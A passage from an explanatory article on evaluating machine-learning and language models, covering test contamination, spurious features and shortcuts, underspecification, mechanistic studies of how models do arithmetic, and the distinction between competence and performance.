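| A shift from post-training data | Each new round of training moves the reference point | Few developers publish this data | A full comparison is affordable |
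| New to the developers too | Practice material for a known test shows preparation | Hidden tests are the only safeguard | The data reveals preparation, but not everything the developers knew |
| Poor performance | Memorised answers make hard questions look in distribution | Scores are still available | Scores can be compared with evidence about the data |

With a closed model, dates can help rule out test questions that were in the training data, since a question about an event that took place after the data was collected cannot have been in it. But the task may still be familiar, as when a new story calls for the same kind of news summary as thousands before it. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* allows for this by placing later events beyond the horizon only when they break with the pattern of earlier data, for instance through a new experimental set-up. Deciding whether an event breaks the pattern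 still requires some knowledge of the earlier data.

Most of these questions can in principle be answered by searching open corpora, but this takes so many resources that Spiesberger and colleagues could examine only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. They found nothing like a MuSR problem in that sample or in the post-training data, which makes MuSR a better test for Olmo 3 than MBPP, although the rest of the pretraining data could still contain similar problems. A search also has to look for reworded versions of the same task, because the usual filters miss almost all of them.

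## What makes a feature superficial or spurious

A model can do well even on an uncontaminated test if some feature of the questions happens to correlate with the right answers. Researchers call such features "superficial", "spurious" or "shortcuts", often using the terms interchangeably.

A **surface feature** is a property of the wording or form of an input, such as a word, a sentence pattern or a layout. A **spurious feature** predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of what makes the answer right. A **shortcut** is a decision rule that uses spurious features and works on the training distribution but not on relevant data from a different distribution. Identifying a surface feature requires only the text, but calling it spurious also requires knowing the task, and saying that a model has learned a shortcut requires knowing how the model behaves.

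### Shortcuts among other decision rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues arrive at shortcuts by narrowing down the set of all possible rules:

1. Start with every rule that leads from an input to an answer. Most do not even fit the training examples.
2. Keep the rules that fit them. Some of these fail on fresh examples from the same distribution, which is overfitting.
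3. Keep the rules that also work on fresh examples. Those that then fail on out-of-distribution data are shortcuts.
4. What remains is the intended rule, which works on the shifted data too.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a simple neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by at least three features: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A test with shapes of random size would have ruled out pixel counting but not position, so a test on shifted inputs exposes a shortcut only if the cue behind it no longer predicts the right answer.

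Nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the right criterion. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually agree on it.

### Where the three notions come apart

Some tasks are about form. When the task is to identify a sentence's language or decide whether two lines rhyme, the right answer depends on spelling and sound, so a model should rely on them.

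A spurious feature can also be part of a text's meaning. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues imagine a model that predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes its prediction. If book reviewers are kinder than clothing reviewers, and book reviews also get more helpful votes, then praise predicts votes without making a review more helpful. Praise is hardly a surface feature, since a reviewer can express it in many ways.

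Real-world correlations can mislead in the same way. A surname ending in "-kov" makes a Russian birthplace more likely, but it does not establish where a particular person was born. Wang, Dong and colleagues (*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, 2025) trained models on invented biographies with such correlations, and the models confidently gave false answers that fitted the surname.

A correlation in the data also does not always lead a model to learn a shortcut. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears as when it does not. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models use such cues by editing them out of sentence pairs without changing the right answer. BERT relied on cues for contradiction that RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same corpus, ignored.

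### A structural example with a cause and an effect

A common way to make "spurious" precise is to ask what causes what. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a system of three equations from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues:

X_inv ← N(0, E²)

Y ← X_inv + N(0, E²)

X_sp ← Y + N(0, 1)

Here N(0, v) is a random number with mean 0 and variance v, and E is the environment, such as the place the data came from. The task is to predict Y. X_inv is a cause of Y, and X_sp is an effect of it.

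The best straight-line prediction of Y from a feature X has the slope Cov(X, Y) / Var(X), the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the feature. For X_inv, both quantities equal E², so the slope is 1 in every environment. For X_sp, the covariance is the variance of Y, which is 2E², and the variance of X_sp is 2E² + 1:

slope on X_sp = 2E² / (2E² + 1)

The slope for predicting from X_sp alone is 2/3 when E² = 1 and 18/19, or about 0.95, when E² = 9. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it held in the past, and they treat the changing slope as a sign of this. A learner with access to both features gives X_inv a weight of 1/(E² + 1) and X_sp the rest, so when E² = 9, the unstable feature X_sp gets nine tenths of the weight.

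It gets so much weight because it predicts well. Suppose one learner uses only X_inv and another only X_sp, and both train where E² = 9. Their average squared errors in four test conditions are:

| Test condition | Rule using X_inv | Rule using X_sp |
|---|---|---|
| E² = 9, as in training | 9 | 0.95 |
| E² = 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| E² = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| E² = 9, but X_sp is now −Y plus noise | 9 | 69 |

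The slope on X_sp differs between the first two conditions, but the rule that uses X_sp still does better in both than the rule based on X_inv alone. It does worse when E² is very small and fails badly when the link between Y and X_sp reverses. Arjovsky and colleagues allow test environments to change the equation for X_sp in any way, for instance by setting X_sp to a million. Across all such environments, only the rule based on X_inv alone has a bounded worst-case error. Someone who expected only modest changes in E would have good reason to use X_sp.

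A different definition reverses these labels. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a feature core if its distribution for a given answer Y is the same in training and test, and spurious if that distribution changes. For a given Y, X_sp is Y plus noise of variance 1, whatever the value of E, while X_inv has variance E²/2, which depends on E. If only E varies, X_sp is therefore the core feature and X_inv the spurious one.

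A feature can be an effect of the answer without being spurious, which gives that definition some appeal. In Lipton and colleagues' example of a pneumonia detector, a cough is an effect of the disease, and nobody calls it a spurious sign of illness.

It is often unclear whether a text causes its label or the reverse. In SNLI, for example, writers composed sentences to fit a given label, and checkers then read those sentences and chose a label themselves.

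### A cue that is right nine times out of ten

The same problem arises in classification. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and some cue agrees with the right label in 90% of the training items. One model uses only the cue, so it gets 90% of these items right. Another applies the intended rule and also gets 90% right, with errors unrelated to the cue.

| Test data | Cue agrees with the label | Accuracy of the cue-only model | Accuracy of the intended rule |
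|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cue uninformative | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Cue reversed | 10% | 10% | 90% |

An ordinary held-out test cannot distinguish the two models. Real models may also mix the rules. A model that follows the cue on a random 30% of items and the intended rule on the rest would score 90%, 78% and 66%.

Arjovsky and colleagues built a case like this from images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into low and high. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on the digit's shape could average more than 75% accuracy. They then coloured the images so colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. An ordinary network scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. The same kind of network scored 73.5% on the training data and 73.0% on the test data when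 the images were grey.

The worse rule scored higher in distribution, so selecting models by that score would favour the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves more generally that, in a regression model, relying on a spurious feature can reduce the error on data from the training distribution.

### Whether a single word should predict the answer

Colour is clearly irrelevant to which digit someone wrote. Words are harder to classify, because nearly every word contributes something to meaning. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues propose a strict criterion. In a task that tests language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the answer. With two labels, this means:

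p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

Gardner and colleagues mostly take the features to be words. A film review that contains "amazing" is more likely to be positive than negative, but a competent speaker would not judge by that word alone, because it can follow a negation or be sarcastic. They therefore count every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. They accept that "amazing" is a useful cue if the aim is only to sort reviews, but object to it when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

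They also model how such correlations arise. A person draws examples from an unbiased pool and, with probability r, rejects any example that has a certain word together with the "wrong" label. Among the examples with that word that remain, the share with the favoured label is:

p = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. If the word occurs 100 times in a data set, that deviation is only half a standard error and looks like chance. If it occurs 10,000 times, the deviation is more than five standard errors. More data from the same process leaves the bias unchanged but makes it easier to detect, and presumably easier for a model to learn. When Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this kind to SNLI, it flagged many words, including ordinary ones such as "to", "for" and "near".

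The criterion depends on what counts as a single feature. If whole phrases count, "the film is brilliant" should predict a positive label, and no sensible data set would make it uninformative. Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a small grammar that generates sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The subject has no effect on the sentiment, but a parameter α controls how often pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaints. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + α)/2, or 90% at α = 0.8, so "pizza" becomes a cue like the one in the classification example.

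Negations and adjectives behave differently. In this grammar, a positive sentence contains "was great" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one contains "was disappointing" or "wasn't great". If all four forms are equally common, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one reverses it. Ordinary writing habits upset this balance, even if nobody deliberately biases the data. Suppose that 10% of positive sentences and 40% of negative ones contain a negation. If the two sentiments are equally common, a sentence with a negation is negative 80% of the time, and one with a positive adjective is positive 69% of the time, so both words violate the criterion.

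Whether a word correlates with the label does not determine whether it affects the label. Eisenstein concludes that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful. For example, it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

The criterion still works well as a rule for designing tests. When all four forms are equally common, a model cannot do better than chance without combining the negation with the adjective. But the criterion is too broad as a definition of "spurious", because it puts "pizza" and "amazing" in the same class.

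### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these cases with two probabilities. Both concern the label an example would have if someone changed one feature and nothing else in the text.

- The **probability of necessity** applies to examples that have the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
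- The **probability of sufficiency** applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, since another name would leave the sentiment unchanged. The word "not", by contrast, is often necessary for recognising a contradiction but seldom sufficient. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and a reader could not tell this without knowing that "not" is there. But many sentences contain "not" without contradicting their premise.

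The same holds for word overlap, a well-known cue for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence reduces the overlap and removes the entailment. Yet "The doctor paid the actor" overlaps with the first sentence just as much as "The actor paid the doctor" does, and it does not follow.

Both probabilities are averages, so they may not hold for individual sentences. A film title is usually irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

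In an experiment on artificial data, Joshi and colleagues found that making a feature statistically independent of the label affected networks differently depending on whether the task required the feature. They trained small networks on sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two numbers were the same. In the other, a 2 anywhere in the sequence reversed that label. When they made the presence of a 2 independent of the label, it became harder to detect in the internal state of the network trained on the first task, but stayed easy to detect in the other network. The second task required knowing whether a 2 was present, even though that alone did not predict the label.

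They found a similar pattern in RoBERTa. Accuracy fell sharply when they erased information about word overlap from the model's internal representation, but not when they erased a planted cue, a pair of exclamation marks.

Joshi and colleagues nevertheless call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and they concede that this may make every feature in language spurious. *Probing the Probes* (2025) instead calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. By that definition, "not" in the example above would not be spurious. The second definition fits better with the idea that a spurious feature plays no part in making the answer right. A model should use a negation when the answer depends on it, and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

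### Counterfactual invariance

For features that really are irrelevant, Veitch and colleagues state what a model should do. Let Z be a property that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A sentiment model that is invariant to cuisine gives the same prediction for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". The model should not be invariant to negation, because removing a negation should change the prediction. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that should flip the answer.

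Nobody can observe how the same reviewer would have written about a different film. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive patterns that an invariant model must show in ordinary data, and these depend on the direction of causation:

- If the answer causes the text, as when a critic's opinion shapes a review, the model's predictions must have the same distribution in every film genre among reviews with the same star rating.
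- If the text causes the answer, as with helpful votes, and a common cause such as product type links praise to votes, the predictions must have the same distribution for kind and unkind reviews overall.

The two requirements usually conflict, so a developer who mistakes the causal structure may train the model to meet the wrong requirement. Meeting the right requirement does not prove that the model is invariant, because the requirement only constrains averages.

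Under certain conditions, the invariant model with the lowest error on the training distribution also has the lowest error of all invariant models on the new data. The shift may change only the non-causal link between Z and the answer, and must leave the causal relations and the proportions of the answers the same. The theorem does not imply that an invariant model will beat every other model on every such test.

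The theory leaves the choice of Z to the analyst. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. In that case, praise contributes to helpfulness through length. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge whether such a dependence is spurious for a particular use.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Human judgements of relevance may also be too narrow. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied image changes that are nearly invisible to people but make a classifier give a wrong answer. They argue that these changes work because they alter patterns that do predict the label. Ordinary training rewards any predictive pattern and does not favour a tail or a pair of ears over a faint texture.

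To test this, they took photographs from CIFAR-10, a data set with ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class. They then labelled it with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class was always changed to one particular other class. Training on the original data gave 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%.

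The lower score is the stronger evidence because the visible features pointed to the wrong answer when classes were exchanged in a fixed way, whereas with random classes they could still have given a little information about the new labels. The classifier must have learned from patterns that people do not notice, and those patterns carried over to new photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that this kind of fragility is a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to an image should not matter. Their result shows that a feature that looks meaningless can be more than an accident of one training sample. It does not show that such features survive a distribution shift, because the ordinary photographs came from the original distribution. Similarly, names ending in "-kov" do predict Russian birthplaces, but a model that relies on that ending will be wrong about many people.

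*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical response to this work, accepts that the patterns are useful for prediction and calls for a theory of which ones are artefacts. Whether a pattern counts as an artefact may depend on what the system is for. If the labels record what people see in a picture, a pattern people can't see doesn't make a label correct. But such a pattern could be a discovery in a medical system meant to find signs of disease that doctors miss.

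### How far "spurious" depends on the task and the shifts

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, find that researchers often judge a correlation by its practical effects, such as whether it helps with the task or conflicts with wider goals, as well as by a formal definition. This is partly unavoidable, because the same feature can be legitimate for one task and spurious for another.

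Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals. The token is irrelevant if the task is to say what a scan shows, but it is legitimate evidence if the task is to estimate how likely a patient at a known hospital is to have pneumonia, because it identifies the hospital and therefore its pneumonia rate.

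Amazon trained a hiring tool on past hiring decisions, and it learned to prefer men. If the earlier recruiters had favoured men, an applicant's sex was a real cause of the decisions used as labels, and a test for whether a feature causes those labels would not reject it. Sex is still a spurious feature here because the company wanted the tool to find strong candidates rather than reproduce past decisions.

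The choice of shifts also matters. In the structural example, the rule based on X_sp did better than the other rule under a moderate change in E, but much worse when the link reversed. Once the task and the range of shifts are fixed, however, an experiment can settle whether a rule fails within that range.

A language model's task changes between training stages and between prompts. In pretraining, the task is to predict text, and a surname is legitimate evidence about which birthplace comes next. The same association becomes spurious when a user asks where a particular person was born and wants a fact, not a likely continuation. Similarly, exclamation marks are relevant when the prompt is to count them, but not when it is to judge whether one sentence implies another.

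## What would show that a model has learned the intended rule

A model has learned the intended rule if it reaches its answers the way the task's designers want, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input. A held-out score cannot establish this, so researchers also examine the model's accuracy on shifted data, how its answers change when the facts change, and the mechanism inside it.

### Underspecification

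D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If only some of these models follow the intended rule, the score can't be used to identify them.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This difference can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. Yet the first pair implies that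 about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak, and the second implies less than 5%.

Training a neural network involves similar arbitrary choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting parameters. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on pixelated ones.

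The researchers also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for a gender shortcut, they compared each model's similarity ratings for "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two ratings correlated with the real share of women in each profession, but the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

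A model may learn a shortcut because the training data leaves the choice of rule open (underspecification) or because training favours the shortcut, as in the coloured-digit experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues. If training favours the shortcut, identically trained copies of the model should share the defect. If the copies differ widely on shifted data, the cause is probably underspecification.

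### What each kind of evidence proves

One criterion is **high accuracy across a stated family of shifts**. The tester chooses several test distributions and a minimum accuracy that the model must reach on each. A pass gives an estimate of how well the model does on those distributions and rules out any shortcut that would have failed on one of them, but it doesn't show how the model does under other shifts. Researchers also disagree about which shifts to include. Hupkes and colleagues note that some researchers test new combinations of familiar parts, others test a wide variety of tasks, and others test the same task on data sets collected differently.

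A stricter behavioural criterion is that a model's answers change when, and only when, the relevant facts change. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) similarly describes competence as performance that depends on the relevant properties and is unaffected by others. Both conditions are necessary, because a model that answers "entailment" to everything is unaffected by irrelevant edits, and a model that changes its answer whenever any word changes always responds to relevant ones.

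Tests for the intended rule use matched pairs of inputs, and scoring each pair as a whole shows more than averaging over single questions. If the two questions in a pair share a cue but have opposite answers, a model that follows the cue answers both the same way, so it gets half the questions right but no whole pairs. A model that guesses at random also gets half the questions right on average, but a quarter of the pairs. If a model scores high on such pairs and its answers stay the same under irrelevant edits, the test shows what the answers depend on, at least for the kinds of edit it includes. Somebody still has to decide which facts are relevant, and the test does not show how the model computes its answers.

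The remaining criterion is **an internal mechanism that carries out the rule** and determines the answer. To test for this, researchers alter the model's internal state and check whether the output changes as the rule predicts. A positive result helps explain why the model is right, which gives some reason to expect right answers on untested inputs. Finding the relevant information inside the model is not enough. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers can sometimes decode a feature from a network even though it contributes little to what the network does.

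A model can also have a sound mechanism and still give wrong answers. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, require that a sound mechanism be present, become active on the input, apply correctly and outweigh any competing mechanisms. They describe a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan that did much worse when researchers forced it to take detours. The researchers concluded that the model was far from having recovered the true street map. A later analysis extracted an accurate map from the model's internal state and traced the errors to a weak signal for the taxi's position. The model therefore had the map but failed the accuracy criterion for detours.

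Queloz and Beckmann cite a version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews reliably by using actors' names, which happened to correlate with praise or criticism in its data. They also warn against assuming that a task has only one mechanism. Twenty searches of GPT-2 for the circuit, or set of connected parts, that performs a task found several circuits with little overlap, each sufficient by itself. If a known circuit is inactive, the model may be using another sound one.

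### The symbolic mechanisms study

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, combined behavioural tests with internal interventions on small networks whose training data they controlled. Each prompt had five tokens. The first three followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and the last two began a new triple for the model to complete with the same pattern. For example, the right answer is "pen" after "cup sun sun hat pen" and "hat" after "cup sun cup hat pen". The real tokens were arbitrary symbols, and in the basic version of the task each was equally likely to appear with either pattern. The intended rule is to compare the third token with the first two.

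The main models used the GPT-2 Small architecture, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In a model that had learned the rule, Li and Webb found three heads that linked the third token to its earlier match. The heads' output was similar for all prompts with the same pattern, whatever the tokens, so it represented an abstract role, A or B. Later layers used this role to select one of the last two tokens as the answer.

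To test whether the role really determined the answer, they swapped it inside the model. For an ABA prompt, the change to the internal state h at the third token was:

h ← h − m_ABA + m_ABB

Here m_ABA and m_ABB are the average states at that position over 1,000 prompts of each pattern. Li and Webb made the change in every layer and left the tokens alone. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gave the answer that the other pattern would require. It depended heavily on the variety of the training data:

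| What varied in training | Values | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200 to 200,000 | Near 0% at 200, 100% from 100,000 |
| Vocabulary size | 50 to 10,000 tokens | 0% at 50, 5% at 100, close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 or 10 | 5% with 2, 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 98% at 0%, near 0% at 100% |

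The models with the fewest prompts failed on new ones, so their low flip rate is expected. The models with a vocabulary of 100 are more interesting, because they had reached 95% accuracy on new prompts when their flip rate was only 5%. The result for the number of patterns is harder to interpret, because the ten patterns were five tokens long instead of three, and this extra length may also have contributed.

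In the tied-token experiment, half of the tied tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. When all tokens are tied, a model can identify the pattern from the third token alone, since a token that is always A can come third only in ABA. For the test, Li and Webb swapped the two groups, so this shortcut gave the wrong pattern. They used vocabularies of 100 to 20,000 tokens.

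On prompts like those in training, accuracy was close to 100% at every level of bias. On reversed prompts, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well if no tokens had been tied, did worse as the share of tied tokens rose, and failed when all were tied. Models with larger vocabularies did well at every level of bias. A simpler network without attention showed the same pattern, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens its accuracy on reversed prompts was perfect at every level of bias.

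With all tokens tied, the shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well, so the task was underspecified. Vocabulary size affected which one the models learned, presumably because the shortcut requires a separate association for every token, while the intended comparison works the same way for all of them.

Training length and model size also mattered. With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when it first reached 95% accuracy, and the rate did not rise until about 6.5 times as far into training. A two-layer model with about half a million parameters learned more slowly, but its flip rate was already 96% by the time it was accurate. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger one learned first.

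Small models like these are only a partial guide to large ones. Queloz and Beckmann regard such findings as proof of what is possible, because a large network should be able to form a general mechanism if a small one can. Li and Webb's results also suggest that the mechanism does not depend on a special feature of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Three altered transformers had flip rates of about 90% or more, and the network without attention reached 100%. But large language models train on far more varied data, which favoured the rule in these experiments, and have far more capacity, which at first favoured the statistical solution.

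Earlier research found that large pretrained language models use some attention heads to infer a pattern and others to apply it to new tokens. Li and Webb's models had the first kind but not the second. A low flip rate does not prove that a model lacks the rule, since the model might represent the roles in a form that adding an average does not change.

### Exact and approximate arithmetic

In Li and Webb's task, a model can follow either the intended rule or a shortcut. Methods of doing arithmetic are harder to sort into these two categories, because networks have learned to add in several ways.

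Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number n, as hours do on a clock. Queloz and Beckmann recount how researchers left a small network training on such sums after it had apparently memorised its examples. When they came back, its accuracy on unseen sums had shot up. Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out the method. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. In effect, it gives every possible answer c a score:

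score(c) = Σₖ cos[2πk(a + b − c) / n]

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k runs over a few speeds of rotation. Every cosine is 1, its maximum, for the right answer. A single slow rotation would barely separate neighbouring answers. With n = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. At k = 20 it scores only 0.44, but some more distant answers come close to 1. Only the right answer scores highly at all of the speeds used. This procedure works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data.

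In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four general language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an exact algorithm or a store of memorised answers. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with numbers up to 1,000. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were responsible for most of the calculation, and 91% of these fitted a simple description. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the score of answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually gets the highest total score.

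When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

A later paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found more order in the arithmetic of a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked "What month is six months after August?", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons form groups that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, one group indicates that the sum is even, and another that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by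 5. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86%.

The two accounts are compatible. A neuron that responds to even sums looks like a crude heuristic on its own, but it is also part of a system that identifies the exact sum. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons for odd and even sums, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

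*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares how these neurons behave in three Llama models on problems written in symbols, words and code. The neurons mostly implemented the same heuristics in all three forms, although agreement was lower for division.

### When a set of heuristics amounts to the rule

Queloz and Beckmann argue that heuristics can be parts of a sound mechanism. Their example is how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the sum as 95. Neither pathway can add by itself, but together they give the exact sum whenever the estimate is that close. The presence of a heuristic therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the rule.

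This argument does not cover a long list of memorised sums, which Millière and Rathkopf exclude because it cannot be applied to new cases. They require the method to be general, but it need not resemble the human one. Llama 3 8B's method of addition is at least general. About half a million addition problems have a sum of 1,000 or less, and the model handles most of them with about 3,200 important neurons, far too few for each problem to have its own.

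Nikankin and colleagues contrast the heuristics with a robust algorithm such as column addition, which works for numbers of any length. Llama 3 8B makes mistakes even within the range of numbers they studied. They add that models reading numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

A set of heuristics can reasonably count as the rule if it gives right answers throughout a stated range of problems, including problems absent from training, and if irrelevant changes to a problem don't affect its answers. By this standard, Llama 3 8B has a good approximation to addition for small numbers, but not the rule itself. A model may also use more than one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds evidence of heuristics in a different task but allows that exact computation may exist alongside them.

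### Competence, performance and slips

Cognitive scientists distinguish between performance and competence, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf adapt it to language models. **Performance** is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and **competence** is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a nervous student may know the material and fail.

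Many studies do not allow for the possibility that a model has learned the intended rule but sometimes fails to apply it. Hupkes and colleagues describe a line of research that takes a generalisation failure as proof that the model did not learn the task as intended. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair to discount such errors in people but not in models.

There is good evidence that models sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the rule. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study in which language models often did worse when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was the better sentence than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two. Answering the question also requires the skill of judging sentences explicitly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example: a model that cannot answer in the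 required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion.

In the month experiment, Llama 3.1 8B often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month. Feucht and colleagues took the model's internal state from questions it had got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and inserted it into ordinary addition prompts. In 63% of these interventions, the model produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example.

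A model can also contain a mechanism that works and still answer wrongly because other mechanisms interfere with it. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could close the right number of brackets in a line of code. The GPT-2 models failed every problem that needed four closing brackets. The researchers then ranked each model's internal components by reliability and strengthened the best ones, which raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. They chose the components using problems with known answers, so the selection may explain part of the gain. But in CodeLlama, a larger model, one component was almost always right by itself, while the full model scored 96%.

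One objection is that the distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any error. If "ideal conditions" means whatever conditions allow the model to succeed, no failure can count against its competence, and the claim that it has learned the rule is untestable. Defining "out of distribution" as whatever inputs the model fails on creates the same problem.

Slips and missing rules tend to produce different patterns of error. Suppose someone knows how to add but has an independent 1% chance of a slip at each digit. Their chance of a fully correct answer is 0.99ⁿ for n digits, or about 90% for 10 digits and 37% for 100. Their mistakes will be scattered, and a second attempt will often correct them. Someone who never learned to carry will get 23 + 45 right every time but will always answer 62 instead of 72 for 27 + 45.

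Some results for language models resemble the first pattern. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), the accuracy of a Gemini Flash model and a DeepSeek model on addition followed a single formula as the numbers got longer. Gemini Pro's accuracy did not fit the formula until the prompt made the model work digit by digit. The paper suggests that the model otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths.

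Other errors are more systematic. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that many of small models' mistakes on school maths problems were not random, and that researchers could detect some of them in a model's internal state before it wrote the first step. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a Gemini model had to find the right verb in a sentence with nested clauses. It chose "cycled around" because that made sense for a bicycle, although the grammar required "orbited".

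A systematic error does not prove that the rule is missing. GPT-2's failures with four brackets were completely systematic, yet strengthening existing components removed many of them. Error patterns can therefore rule out some explanations, but they are not always enough to identify the right one. Researchers who attribute a model's errors to an obstacle should name it in advance, remove it without giving away the answer, and check whether the errors disappear.

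## When a lower score is a generalisation failure

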